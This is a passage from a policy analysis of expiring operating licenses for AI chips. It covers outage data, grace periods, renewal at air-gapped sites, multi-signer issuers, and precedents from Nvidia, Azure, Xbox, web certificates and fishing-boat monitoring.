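Donnellan and colleagues collected 122 publicly reported outages from 2025. Operators resolved 55% of them within 12 hours, but the share that lasted more than 48 hours rose for the second year in a row. One reason was more damage to land and undersea cables, the leading cause of these outages in 2025. A crew has to travel to a broken cable to repair it, often after several companies have coordinated the work, whereas engineers can sometimes fix a software fault remotely.

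Some of the worst events lasted much longer. A cooling failure at a CyrusOne data center disrupted financial markets for 11 hours. Ransomware stopped online sales at the British retailer Marks & Spencer for 46 days and shut down manufacturing at Jaguar for five weeks. A license valid for a week would have outlasted the cooling failure, but not an attack that cut a company off from the issuer for a month.

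These figures overstate the length of a typical outage because a large failure is more likely to make the news than a connection lost for ten minutes. The 55% figure therefore applies only to outages serious enough to become public. A monitor would need records of every lost connection to choose a grace period, and Uptime's public data doesn't include them.

The length of an outage also depends on which service the customer needs. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025, when an error in an automated system left an important database without a working internet address. Engineers restored the address records in about two and a half hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for 14 hours. Some clusters in Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse service, were down for up to 28 hours because their credentials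 had expired during the failure. The system tried to replace the underlying machines, but couldn't while new machines were failing to start.

### What a grace period would filter out

A simple model shows how the alarm grace affects the number of false alarms. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 sites, each of which loses contact four times a year for an average of four hours. The model assumes that the lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and the chance of a longer one falls steadily. If the chips report almost continuously, an outage raises an alarm whenever it outlasts the grace period:

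false alarms per year = 1,000 × 4 × e<sup>−24/4</sup> ≈ 10

A 24-hour grace period would therefore filter out all but ten of the 4,000 outages. A 48-hour grace period would leave about one false alarm in 40 years.

Real outages probably don't follow an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, an outage that has lasted a day is just as likely to end in the next hour as one that has just begun. In practice, an outage that has lasted a day probably has a cause that is difficult to fix, such as a broken undersea cable or a ransomware attack. The model also implies that only 5% of outages last longer than 12 hours. Among the publicly reported outages of 2025, the figure was 45%, though part of the difference arises because large failures are more likely to be reported.

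The last column of the table shows a distribution with a longer tail. Here 95% of outages last two hours on average and the other 5% last 42 hours on average. The overall average is still four hours.

| Alarm grace | False alarms a year, exponential | False alarms a year, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1,472 | 696 |
| 12 hours | 199 | 160 |
| 24 hours | 10 | 113 |
| 48 hours | 0.02 | 64 |
| 7 days | Practically none | 4 |

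When the grace period is short, the long tail produces fewer false alarms than there would be without it, because more of the outages are very short. When the grace period is 24 hours, it produces 11 times as many. Extending the grace period to 48 hours removes fewer than half of those alarms and gives a cheater another day. A monitor that knew only the average outage length could choose a grace period that looked ample and still receive two false alarms a week.

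Reporting less often would also reduce false alarms, since many outages would end before a report was due. With daily reports and a 24-hour grace period, the exponential model gives fewer than two false alarms a year instead of ten. The long-tailed model still gives about 86, because an outage that lasts for days will cause a missed report no matter when it starts.

The earlier estimate for location checks assumed $10,000 a visit. If the monitor sent an inspector after every alarm at that price, ten false alarms a year would cost $100,000, and 113 would cost $1.1 million. A phone call or a look at public reports of network trouble would resolve many of them for less. The alarms would also tend to come in groups, because one broken cable can cut off many sites. A shared cause would make them easier to explain, but so many at once could overwhelm a small staff.

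The same reasoning applies to locks, which cost far more than false alarms. In the month-long example at the start, a chip always had at least three days left on its license, followed by two days of lock grace, so only an outage of at least five days could lock it. If every outage began at the worst moment, chips would lock at about 11 of the 1,000 sites each year in the long-tailed model, and at practically none in the exponential one. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, to leave time to restore communication. Such licenses would outlast most outages, but a few sites would still need another way to receive them.

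### When a whole site restarts

Petrie's embedded design resets a chip's allowance to zero when the chip loses power, so a power cut could lock a site even if its licenses had weeks to run. Power problems caused 45% of the most recent serious outages that data center operators described in Uptime's 2025 survey. Dedicated AI sites may be more vulnerable to power cuts, since companies built some of the large ones quickly, with less backup equipment than an ordinary data center. Donnellan and colleagues see a trend toward sturdier designs, but say the failure rate at these sites is not yet well understood.

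After a power cut, every chip on the site would need a license at the same time. With 1,000 security blocks per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would need 100 million signed licenses. The requests would total only about a gigabyte, by Petrie's estimate of ten kilobytes per chip, but signing the licenses could take longer than sending them. An issuer with twice the capacity needed for the 23,000 licenses a second in the earlier example could use the spare half for the restarted site and finish signing in 72 minutes. The 2024 firmware design would avoid most of this load, because it needs only one license per chip and accepts stored ones.

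A surge of renewals prolonged the AWS failure. Amazon's management system holds a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. The checks depended on the failed database, so the leases gradually ran out. When the database came back, the system tried to renew all of them at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management servers, and all the leases were valid again three hours after the original fault ended.

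Virtual machines already running kept working throughout, because an expired lease only prevented the server from starting new ones. If the leases had instead been licenses that locked chips on expiry, all the affected servers would have stopped. The grace period before chips lock therefore has to cover both the outage and the time needed to renew everyone's licenses afterward.

Nonces, the random numbers that licenses must match, could make such a surge worse. If the security blocks generated a new nonce whenever a request timed out, a license that arrived late would no longer match, and the issuer would have signed it for nothing. The blocks could instead keep the same nonce until a valid license arrived, and the operator could restart the site's machines in groups. AWS has since said it will test its lease recovery at scale and limit new work in a related system based on the length of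 the queue.

A cluster could also lose time waiting for a license whenever a single chip or server restarts. Lablup's list of common chip faults includes some that require resetting the chip or rebooting its server. If Meta's cluster of 100,000 chips had to wait one minute for a license after each of its 80 daily failures, it would lose 80 minutes a day, or 5.6% of its time. That is more than it would lose to hourly renewals if one in a million failed. Operators could avoid these delays by keeping spare chips switched on and licensed to replace any that fail. Meta already keeps spare chips on standby to shorten its restarts.

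### What an idle hour costs

The rent a cluster could have earned is a rough measure of what downtime costs. Rental prices vary with the chip and the contract, so the figures below are based on an assumed round price of $2 per chip per hour and scale in proportion to it. At that price, a cluster of 100,000 chips loses $200,000 for every hour it is idle.

| Event | Time lost | Cost at $2 per chip per hour |
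|---|---|---|
| One locked chip stops the job | 27 minutes | $89,000 |
| Nine such stoppages in 90 days | 4 hours | $800,000 |
| 216 such stoppages in 90 days | 96 hours | $19 million |
| Every chip locks for a day | 24 hours | $4.8 million |
| Every chip locks for a week | 168 hours | $34 million |

For comparison, one in five operators in Uptime's 2025 survey said their most recent major outage cost more than $1 million. The example cluster would pass that amount after five idle hours. Rent is an imperfect measure of the loss. An idle cluster uses less electricity, but a company racing to release a model might value a lost week at much more than the rent.

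A failure at the issuer would cost far more in total because it would affect many companies at once. If one issuer licensed a million chips and their licenses ran out during an outage, each hour would cost $2 million in lost rent. If renewals were then delayed for three hours after engineers fixed the fault, as happened at AWS, that delay would add $6 million.

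## Can chips renew without a permanent connection, and on whom would they depend?

A licensed chip needs an occasional message from the license issuer, but not a live network connection. A license works equally well whether it arrives by fiber, by satellite or on a memory stick, and a courier can carry usage reports too. A timed location check does need a live connection, because the server has to receive the chip's reply within milliseconds.

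The difference matters most at air-gapped sites, such as those for military computing, which operators keep separate from outside networks to protect secrets. O'Gara and colleagues expect that hardware-enabled mechanisms would have to cover commercial chips as well as government and military ones, for which they consider privacy concerns especially acute.

### Carrying licenses in by hand

Petrie's 2024 firmware design makes renewal without a permanent connection fairly easy, since the owner only has to send in the chips' identity numbers. These never change, so the owner only needs to update the list when adding or replacing chips. If each license were 200 bytes, a set for 100,000 chips would be 20 megabytes.

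The embedded design of 2025 needs a two-way exchange for each renewal, because every license has to match a fresh nonce. Someone inside the site would copy the chips' nonces to a drive and give the drive to a security officer to inspect. A courier would then take it to a computer with an outside connection, wait for the issuer to sign the licenses, and bring them back. Meanwhile, the chips could keep working on the rest of their old allowance.

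The license therefore has to last longer than the round trip. If the courier needs two days, a one-day license would run out before the next one arrived.

Restarts are harder to deal with because a chip of the 2025 design loses its allowance when the power goes off. A power cut at an air-gapped site would idle every chip until the courier returned. If that took two days, a site with 100,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each would lose $9.6 million in rent. If the site also had 80 ordinary faults a day, as Meta's largest cluster did, and each meant restarting an eight-chip server, about 1,280 chips would be idle at any time, even with a courier leaving daily. That is 1.3% of the site's chips, few enough for spares to cover.

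A satellite link would be faster than a courier, and Petrie suggests one for emergencies. The embedded design sends out about ten kilobytes of nonces per chip, or a gigabyte for 100,000 chips. The returning signatures would total about four gigabytes, assuming a common 64-byte format. A link of ten megabits per second could carry all five gigabytes in a little over an hour, but a basic link of 100 kilobits per second would need four and a half days. That basic link could deliver the firmware design's 20 megabytes in 27 minutes.

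### A gigabyte of random numbers

Petrie concedes that sending out nonces may raise fears of leaks, especially at air-gapped sites. Stealing a model with a trillion parameters, stored in a byte each, would take 1,000 renewals at a gigabyte per renewal, or 19 years at one renewal a week. But a gigabyte can hold about 170 million words of text, and two nonces are enough to carry a 256-bit encryption key. Properly encrypted data looks like random numbers, so a security officer who examined the drive couldn't tell whether it held nonces or stolen data.

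An intruder who replaced many nonces with stolen data would expose the theft, because the issuer would sign licenses for the false nonces, the blocks would reject them, and the chips would lock. If the intruder replaced only a few, the locked chips might pass for faulty ones. A dishonest manufacturer could avoid locking any chips by building blocks that send out encrypted secrets as their nonces and accept the licenses that come back. To guard against this kind of tampering, Petrie proposes auditing the design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips.

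Predictable nonces would greatly simplify the officer's job. With Petrie's blocks that count their used licenses, the officer could check that every count had gone up by one since the last renewal. The issuer could also work out the next nonces, so nothing would have to leave the site. But the issuer would then need evidence of use to prevent stockpiling.

That evidence could be a short signed statement, in plain text, of the chip's identity number and its latest license number. The officer could read all of it except the signature, which would look random. With 64-byte signatures, 100,000 chips would send out 6.4 megabytes that nobody could inspect, less than a hundredth of the gigabyte of nonces.

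*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes another safeguard, a data diode, which physically carries data in only one direction. Licenses could enter through the diode as often as the issuer liked, and nothing could leave by the same path. This suits designs in which the chip doesn't have to send a new request for each license. If each license must instead match a random nonce generated by the chip, a courier would still have to carry the nonce out, and the diode would replace only the return trip.

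### Fewer trips and longer stopping times

Longer licenses mean fewer chances for a leak and less work for the security officer, but the chips also take longer to stop once the issuer quits renewing them. Suppose an air-gapped site has 100,000 H100-class chips of the 2025 design, and a courier needs a day each way. The site sends its request when the chips have three days left, so they have two days left when the issuer signs and one when the new licenses arrive. If the issuer signs no more licenses after that, the chips can run for two days plus the full length of the new license, counted from the signing.

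| License allowance | Round trips a year | Nonces sent out a year | Longest run after the last signature | Operations in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 52 | 52 GB | 9 days | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 30 days | 12 | 12 GB | 32 days | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 90 days | 4 | 4 GB | 92 days | 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

A weekly trip seems manageable for a site that already employs security staff. Quarterly trips would be more convenient, but would give the cluster enough time between trips to exceed the old American reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations three times over. The site's secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders are less likely to notice a violation there by other means.

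The Chip Security Act avoids the renewal problem by not requiring licenses. Trade associations objected that many data centers are air-gapped and couldn't comply. The CAIS Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, answers that these sites could use the bill's on-site audits or company attestations, which need no network. Both methods would show where the chips were without limiting how they were used.

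An inspector could combine an audit with licensing by visiting every quarter, counting the chips, and handing over licenses for those present. Under the firmware design, no data would have to leave the site electronically, and the licenses on missing chips would expire within about three months.

### Rules on the chip, renewed by broadcast

A different approach reduces the need for reports by having the chip enforce the rules itself. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calls this flexHEG. Each accelerator would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor that monitors all the data and instructions going in and out. It could, for example, stop a training run from exceeding a set number of operations. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator.

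The rules would reach the chip as firmware, and the secure processor would block the accelerator unless the owner installed updates regularly, perhaps every three months. A companion memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), describes "periodic broadcast updates" that several parties would sign together. Because the same update could serve every chip, the issuer would avoid the billions of separate signatures a day that the embedded design needs for a million chips. An air-gapped site could receive the broadcast through a data diode.

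Petrie and colleagues also promise that the device would never "phone home" without the owner's permission and review. The code would be open source, so owners could compile each update themselves and compare it with the signed version. For a military site, this would be much better than sending out a gigabyte of random numbers.

However, a broadcast returns no information to the monitor. The monitor would know that any working chip had received a recent update, provided the enclosure and its clock were sound, but it wouldn't know how many chips were working, where they were, who had them or what they were computing. A smuggled chip could pick up the broadcast as easily as a lawful one. The signers could add a list of stolen chips to the update and have the secure processor check it, but someone would first have to discover the theft by other means.

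Whether this matters depends on how good the rules are. The chip can immediately block any violation it recognizes, which makes the reporting interval irrelevant in those cases. But no report will reveal a violation that the rules miss, so under this scheme it could go undetected indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, acknowledge that the rules will miss some violations, since whether a use is malicious often depends on what people do with the results of a computation. They suggest enforcing the clearest rules on the chip and requiring developers to share verifiable safety tests for other powerful models.

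The update period also determines how long a loophole stays open. With three-month updates, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months, during which the 100,000-chip cluster could perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Aarne and Petrie would therefore start with updates that last perhaps a month, while the firmware is new and likely to contain bugs, and lengthen the period later. They also warn that a state could delay its updates until its rivals had installed theirs, and then be the only one still able to break the new rule.

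FlexHEG is further from use than firmware licensing. Petrie and colleagues reported work on a prototype made from ordinary components for under $5,000, but they didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements. They were confident that some version was feasible but unsure how secure it could be.

### When the issuer is a rival

Both approaches leave the owner dependent on whoever signs the licenses. An issuer could refuse to renew for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as a trade dispute, and the chips would stop just as they would after a violation. *Secure, Governable Chips* and the RAND paper were written with American export controls in mind, so buyers abroad could reasonably expect the issuer to be American.

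China has already objected to the possibility of remote control. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature.

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company has also argued that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors," according to the CAIS Action Fund. An operating license doesn't fit that description, because it is useful to a regulator only if the user can't renew it alone. Nvidia has accepted more verification since then. Its November 2026 program includes the location tool for cloud providers outside the United States and a compliance chief who will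 report to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). But a chip that fails a location check can keep computing.

The Chip Security Act does not require kill switches, but it does not forbid them either. The CAIS Action Fund, trying to reassure critics, incorrectly says that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. A foreign buyer worried that policy might change later would have good reason to care about the difference.

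A government could issue the licenses for chips on its own territory, so it wouldn't depend on a foreign power. Armed forces might accept no other arrangement. But the licenses would restrain companies and thieves, not the government, so they would do little to reassure a rival that had signed an agreement with it.

### Sharing the power to sign

Most proposals for international use divide the power among several signers. A chip might hold the public keys of three issuers and require valid signatures from one, two or all of them. The number required affects how easily the signers can stop a chip, how easily a thief can keep one running, and how often honest owners lose service. The last column assumes that each issuer is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others.

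| Signatures required | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Keys a thief must steal | Share of time when nobody can renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |
| All three | 1 | 3 | 3% |

Requiring all three issuers to sign gives the shortest stopping time, because any one of them can end renewals without waiting for the others. It also lets any issuer coerce the others by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie describe an especially dangerous case in which a state secretly finds a way around the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign for everyone else's.

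At the other extreme, a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to renew a license. Aarne and Petrie suggest this for operating licenses because disabling a chip would then require all those states to agree. This protects owners well against political pressure, but an owner with one friendly issuer would never have to stop, so the license would set no time limit for the states most likely to worry their rivals.

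In 2024, Petrie gave the example of a two-thirds requirement, which lies between these extremes. Two issuers would have to agree to stop a chip, and the time they need to agree adds to the stopping time. In the earlier example, chips that renewed until refused could run for 18 days, or for 25 if the second issuer took a week longer than the first to be convinced. Two of the three issuers could also act together against the third. Aarne and Petrie think this risk would lead major states to demand a veto.

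Aarne and Petrie would require every signer to approve a change to the rules but let a smaller number extend the rules already in force. A deadlock would then leave the old rules in place instead of locking every chip. However, a signer could approve a stricter update in public and secretly sign an extension of the old rules for its own data centers. One remedy is to have the chips prove which version they are running, but a state could hide some of its chips by claiming they were lost in transit. Another is to keep each signer's key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that device to further research.

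Aarne and Petrie also think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one with binding rules built into the chips, provided it could control the risks that led to the agreement. Under verification alone, a state that catches another cheating can drop the restrictions at once, whereas with built-in rules it may need time to unlock its own chips while the cheater pulls ahead. They make an exception for violations that could do decisive damage before anyone had time to respond.

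### Lost and stolen keys

An issuer could also lose every copy of its private key, and then nobody could sign another license. Under the firmware design, an update could replace the matching public key, but the embedded design fixes that key, so every chip that relied on it would stop permanently when its allowance ran out.

Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, inside specialized hardware that protects keys. Backups don't change the stopping time by themselves, but the owner's licenses have to last until the issuer can restore a backup. If restoring it took five days and the chips' licenses had three days left, the chips would be idle for two days. Covering the gap by renewing earlier or issuing longer licenses would also lengthen the stopping time for cheaters.

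Theft has the opposite effect, because whoever holds a stolen key can sign licenses forever, and the chips that accept that key never have to stop. Replacing the public key through a firmware update would protect honest owners, but a cheating owner could decline to install it. Requiring several signatures helps because a thief would have to steal keys from more than one issuer. Petrie's suggestion of separate keys for separate batches of chips would limit the damage, though perhaps not enough. If a million chips were split into ten equal batches, one stolen key would still unlock 100,000 chips, as many as in the example cluster.

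### An issuer out of reach

A war or a severed cable could cut a country off from an issuer that was still willing to renew. Licenses that last for days, as Petrie recommends, would leave time to switch to a satellite link or a courier arranged in advance. An air-gapped site would be better prepared than an ordinary data center, because it would already have a courier and a procedure.

The issuer could also supply emergency licenses in advance, for the owner to open only in a crisis. If the owner kept them, the monitor would have to count them as stored licenses, because a cheater could open them on the first day of a violation. A 14-day emergency license would raise the stopping time for silent chips in the earlier example from 16 days to 30. A neutral country could instead hold the licenses and release them only after confirming the emergency. The stopping time would then stay at 16 days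 unless the neutral country made a mistake, but the owner would depend on reaching that country in a crisis.

Emergency licenses would suit the firmware design, which accepts licenses that the issuer signed earlier. They would work badly with random nonces, because a block changes its nonce after every renewal and every power cut. The issuer would have to replace the emergency license each time, and a blackout would make it useless.

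The last fallback is the baseline of uses that nobody can revoke, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. Large training runs would stop on schedule, but a hospital could keep using an approved model throughout the crisis. Owners could then accept shorter licenses, because the baseline uses would continue even if they lost one. But Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology, so the first licensed chips would probably lack one.

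## What do existing systems with compulsory check-ins show?

Nobody has yet run AI chips under operating licenses that expire, but many other systems have to check in. Software companies use check-ins to enforce payment, websites depend on certificates that expire, and the European Union tracks fishing boats by satellite. The schedules for these systems and some of their failures are public.

### Nvidia's one-day licenses

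The closest precedent is Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines (simulated computers on one server) share a graphics chip. Each virtual machine borrows a license from a license server when it starts. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a license lasts one day by default, and a customer can choose any period from ten minutes to seven days.

Machines renew long before their licenses run out. When Nvidia tested how many machines one server could support, it set the renewal interval to 15% of the license period. On that schedule, a machine with a one-day license would try to renew every 3.6 hours and have six chances before the license expired.

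A machine without a license runs at full speed for 20 minutes after starting. The software then limits the display to 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for running AI and other general calculations on its chips. After 24 hours, CUDA stops working. Full performance returns when the machine gets a license, although users may have to restart some programs.

Nvidia refers customers to the same rules if their machines lose contact with the license server. But those rules count time from when the machine started, so it is unclear how quickly a machine that had been running for weeks would slow down once its license expired. If the count restarted at expiry, a machine with a one-day license could use CUDA for up to two days after its last renewal, though at reduced speed for most of the second day.

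Counting from startup also seems to leave a loophole, since a customer could keep an unlicensed machine at full speed by restarting it every 20 minutes. That would be too disruptive for office work, but a small training job might still be practical if it saved its progress before each restart. Petrie's embedded design avoids this loophole because a restart erases the chip's allowance.

The one-day license is also a poor guide to how soon Nvidia could stop a customer. A customer can run the license server in its own data center, disconnected from Nvidia, and load licenses onto it by hand from a file. Since version 3.4 of the licensing system, that file has been valid for three years. The machines may renew every few hours, but the server they renew with could run for three years without contacting Nvidia. A country that ran its own license server for accelerators would be in the same position.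 An agreement would therefore have to limit how long the server could sign licenses without outside approval, as well as how long each license lasted.

One of Nvidia's safeguards against cheating sometimes blocks honest customers. A license request fails if the clocks of the machine and the server differ by more than ten minutes, a rule meant to stop customers from winding a clock back. Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* lists a computer that hasn't adjusted for daylight saving time as a common cause of these failures, and classifies the problem as "Not a bug". A customer who controlled both the machine and the server could presumably pass the check by setting both clocks back together.

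Long licenses have caused trouble too. A machine that crashes doesn't return its license, and Nvidia warns that the license can stay checked out for seven days, leaving too few for other machines. Nvidia suggests using a shorter license. Petrie's firmware design wouldn't have this problem, because each license works on only one chip.

Nvidia has also tested how a license server handles many machines requesting licenses at once, as they would after a power cut. A small server took 50 seconds to handle 1,000 simulated machines that made their requests within 20 seconds. At that rate, 100,000 machines would take about 83 minutes, though a customer could divide them among several servers.

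### What keeps working after a missed check-in

Microsoft allows a much longer gap between check-ins for Azure Local, which runs its cloud services on a customer's own servers. The servers must synchronize with Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days. If they don't, Microsoft lists the cluster as "Out of policy" and reduces its functions, but everything already running continues. According to Microsoft's *Azure Stack HCI FAQ*, which uses the product's earlier name, the customer can't create new virtual machines until the cluster synchronizes again.

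This rule protects a business from a sudden stoppage, but it would do little to stop a forbidden training run. The owner could start the run, cut the connection and continue for months, as long as the run didn't need a new virtual machine. The expired leases in the AWS failure also blocked new virtual machines without stopping those already running.

Azure Local customers who use Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, face a separate, harsher limit. Kubernetes certificates on Azure Local last 30 days, and Microsoft warns that a cluster that stays offline longer may stop working. Similarly, a regulator might intend chips in a licensed data center only to slow down after a missed renewal, but some other credential could expire during the outage and stop the work completely.

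Owners may also not notice that they have missed a deadline. In one of Microsoft's *284 questions with Azure Local tags*, a customer investigated why they couldn't create a virtual machine and found that the cluster was out of policy. This is a single case, but it suggests that a chip should warn its owner well before its license expires.

Microsoft has since made exceptions to the 30-day rule. It first offered a disconnected version as a preview for organizations that, in Microsoft's words, could "show a valid business need". *Worried Europeans can now cut Azure's phone cord completely* reports that Azure Local can now run without any cloud connection, and links the change to European fears that service could be interrupted or that American officials could obtain customers' data. Microsoft can make these exceptions because the exempted customers still pay for the product, but an issuer of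 chip licenses that exempted every government with the same worry would have little left to enforce.

HashiCorp, now part of IBM, relies on reports alone. Its Vault software, which stores passwords and encryption keys, sends a usage report roughly every 24 hours. HashiCorp's *Automated license utilization reporting* does not mention a grace period or a lock. If a firewall blocks the report, Vault records an error in the customer's log, and HashiCorp asks the customer to fix the network and check again in 24 hours.

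HashiCorp loses little information when a report is missed, because each report contains an estimate for the current month and a complete count for the previous month. The count therefore has some of the advantages of a cumulative meter. But when a customer upgrades from version 1.8 or earlier, part of the count restarts, because the old versions didn't record the identifiers that prevent double counting. A firmware update that changed how a chip counted operations could leave a similar gap, and an owner might time a violation to fall within it.

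HashiCorp customers with air-gapped systems can export a signed file, review it and upload it from elsewhere. The company's *Manual license utilization reporting* refers them to their license agreements for the required frequency. The procedure resembles the courier route for air-gapped accelerators, except that the worst consequence of a late file is a contract dispute.

### The Xbox One's 24-hour limit

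Microsoft (2013) once planned a much stricter rule for game consoles. It announced on June 6, 2013, that owners of the coming Xbox One could play offline for up to 24 hours on their main console, or one hour on another console where they had logged in to use their games. Games would then stop working until the console reconnected, but live television and films on disc would still play.

The check-in would show, among other things, whether the owner had resold a game or given it to a friend. The one-hour limit makes sense if Microsoft was worried about sharing, because with a longer limit an owner could log in on a friend's console, disconnect it and leave the friend with a whole library of games for the day. A chip regulator could likewise require more frequent check-ins where diversion was more likely.

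Players were already suspicious of such rules. Earlier that year, a new *SimCity* game had required a permanent connection, and Roese and Meagher call its release a "disaster" in a business school case study. They also say that Don Mattrick, who led Microsoft's games business, made the reaction worse by dismissing players' concerns. On June 19, 13 days after the announcement, Microsoft (2013) dropped the 24-hour requirement. Owners would have to connect once to set up the console and could then play disc games offline indefinitely. Gaudiosi (2013) attributed the reversal to fierce online criticism.

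The rule never took effect, so it provides no evidence on how often check-ins would have failed. It does show how strongly buyers can object to a lock before it has blocked anyone's use. Microsoft also had an easy alternative, because a game disc can be in only one console at a time and so limits sharing by itself, whereas no physical object limits computation in the same way.

### Why web certificates now expire sooner

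Web security supports the case for letting permission expire instead of trying to withdraw it. A website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate issued by a certificate authority. If a thief steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate. Browsers can check for this by downloading a list of revoked certificates or querying the authority about a particular one. Browsers that query the authority have usually connected to the site anyway if they received no answer, because otherwise a fault at the authority would make many sites unreachable. A thief who controls a user's connection can therefore block the answer and keep using the stolen key.

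Remote shutdown of chips has the same weakness, and license expiry avoids it in the same way. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, has used a 90-day lifetime since 2015. In 2025 it shut down the service browsers used to check individual certificates, partly because the checks revealed which sites people were visiting. It also began issuing certificates that last about six days. If someone steals the key to one of these, the certificate becomes useless within a week even if nobody notices.

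The rest of the web is also shortening certificate lifetimes, but more slowly. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted in April 2025 to reduce the maximum lifetime. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

Expired certificates have caused some large outages. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain. In February 2020, Microsoft Teams went down for several hours because Microsoft had let a certificate expire. Shorter certificate lifetimes give operators more deadlines to miss, but they also make manual renewal so tedious that operators have to automate it, and then nobody has to remember the deadlines. There seems to be no consistent public count of these outages, so the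 overall effect of shorter lifetimes is uncertain.

Shorter automated renewal cycles leave less time to repair a fault. Let's Encrypt has long advised customers to renew 90-day certificates after 60 days, which leaves 30 days to notice that the renewal program has broken. Renewing a six-day certificate two-thirds of the way through its life leaves only two days. The Forum's gradual timetable gives operators several years to automate before the shortest limit applies. Chip licenses could follow a similar path, starting long and becoming shorter as owners gained experience. Aarne and Petrie propose the opposite order for flexHEG updates.

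### Fishing boats with broken transmitters

Fishing boats are a more adversarial case, since a captain can profit from fishing in closed waters. The EU requires larger boats to carry a satellite transmitter, and its Implementing Regulation 404/2011 required national authorities to receive each boat's position at least once every two hours. The EU revised its fisheries control law in 2023, so the current interval may differ.

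If the transmitter failed, the captain had to send the boat's position every four hours by other means. If the authorities received nothing for 12 hours, they had to notify the captain or the boat's operator. The boat could finish its trip but couldn't leave port again until the transmitter worked, unless the authorities allowed it to sail for repairs. If a boat went silent for 12 hours on more than three occasions in a year, the authorities had to have its transmitter thoroughly checked.

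A boat traveling at ten knots covers 120 nautical miles in 12 hours, far enough to enter closed waters and start fishing. The captain's own reports are weak evidence, because a captain who switches off the transmitter can also report a false position. AI chips could provide stronger evidence, because a chip's signed usage report is as hard to forge when a courier carries it as when it travels over the usual network.

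The port rule could also apply to chips. A cluster that lost its connection might continue its current job while the owner sent reports by satellite, but it could not start another job until the connection worked again. But a boat has to return to port within days or weeks to refuel and sell its catch, whereas a training run can last for months. An owner could also describe a long series of experiments as one job.

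### How far the comparison goes

| System | Check-in interval or license length | Grace | Result of silence | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia virtual GPU software | One-day license by default | 20 minutes at full speed, counted from startup | Slower computing, then no CUDA after 24 hours | Honest customers' requests fail when clocks disagree |
| Azure Local | 30 days | None stated | No new virtual machines, but existing ones continue | A customer found the lapse only after losing a function |
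| HashiCorp Vault | About 24 hours | None stated | An error in the customer's log | Firewalls can block reports |
| Xbox One (withdrawn) | 24 hours, or one hour on a second console | None stated | Games stop, but television and films continue | Protests ended the plan in 13 days |
| Web certificates | At most 200 days, and about six for the shortest from Let's Encrypt | None | Browsers warn visitors that the site may be unsafe | Missed renewals have caused large outages |
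| EU fishing boats (2011 rules) | Two hours | 12 hours before the authorities had to contact the boat | Position reports by other means, and no new trip until repair | Captains could report false positions |

Most of these operators can tolerate some cheating, and Nvidia does so openly. For some uses of its virtual GPU software, the license agreement requires a customer to pay, but the software does not enforce this. For others, the customer needs a license for every simultaneous user, but the software checks for just one. Nvidia might lose about 5% of its revenue from the product if one customer in 20 cheated. An agreement that bans training models considered too dangerous can tolerate less cheating, because it might fail completely if one cluster in 20 trained such a model.

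Governments evading an AI agreement would also be very different from companies evading a software license. A company that evades a license saves the price of the license, so it has little reason to spend millions of dollars to defeat the check. A government hiding a project with military value might readily spend that much, and could assign its own chip engineers to the task. HashiCorp can sue a customer over missing reports, but a country that had signed an AI agreement might have no court that could compel its rival to comply. A low rate of tampering in commercial systems would therefore be weak evidence that the same mechanism would resist a state.

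The reliability of these systems is also a poor guide to what a lock would cost. When a virtual machine fails to renew its license, it may run slowly for a few hours. One locked chip can halt a whole training run, so a failure rate that Nvidia's software customers barely notice could be expensive for an AI developer.

Check-ins for fishing boats are the closest parallel to monitoring a determined cheat, but fishing rules are easier to enforce than an AI agreement would be, because a boat that has fished illegally still has to land its catch and inspectors can meet it at the dock. A developer can copy a finished model onto a drive and take it out of the building before inspectors arrive.

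## How could the interval and the grace periods be chosen together?

O'Gara and colleagues left open how much work one license should allow, and commercial schedules don't settle it, because companies chose them to protect revenue. Nuclear inspectors and designers of computer file systems have already faced a similar choice. The inspectors work backward from the time a state would need to build a bomb. The designers weigh the extra work of frequent renewals against the delay of waiting for a permission to run out.

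### Working backward from breakout time

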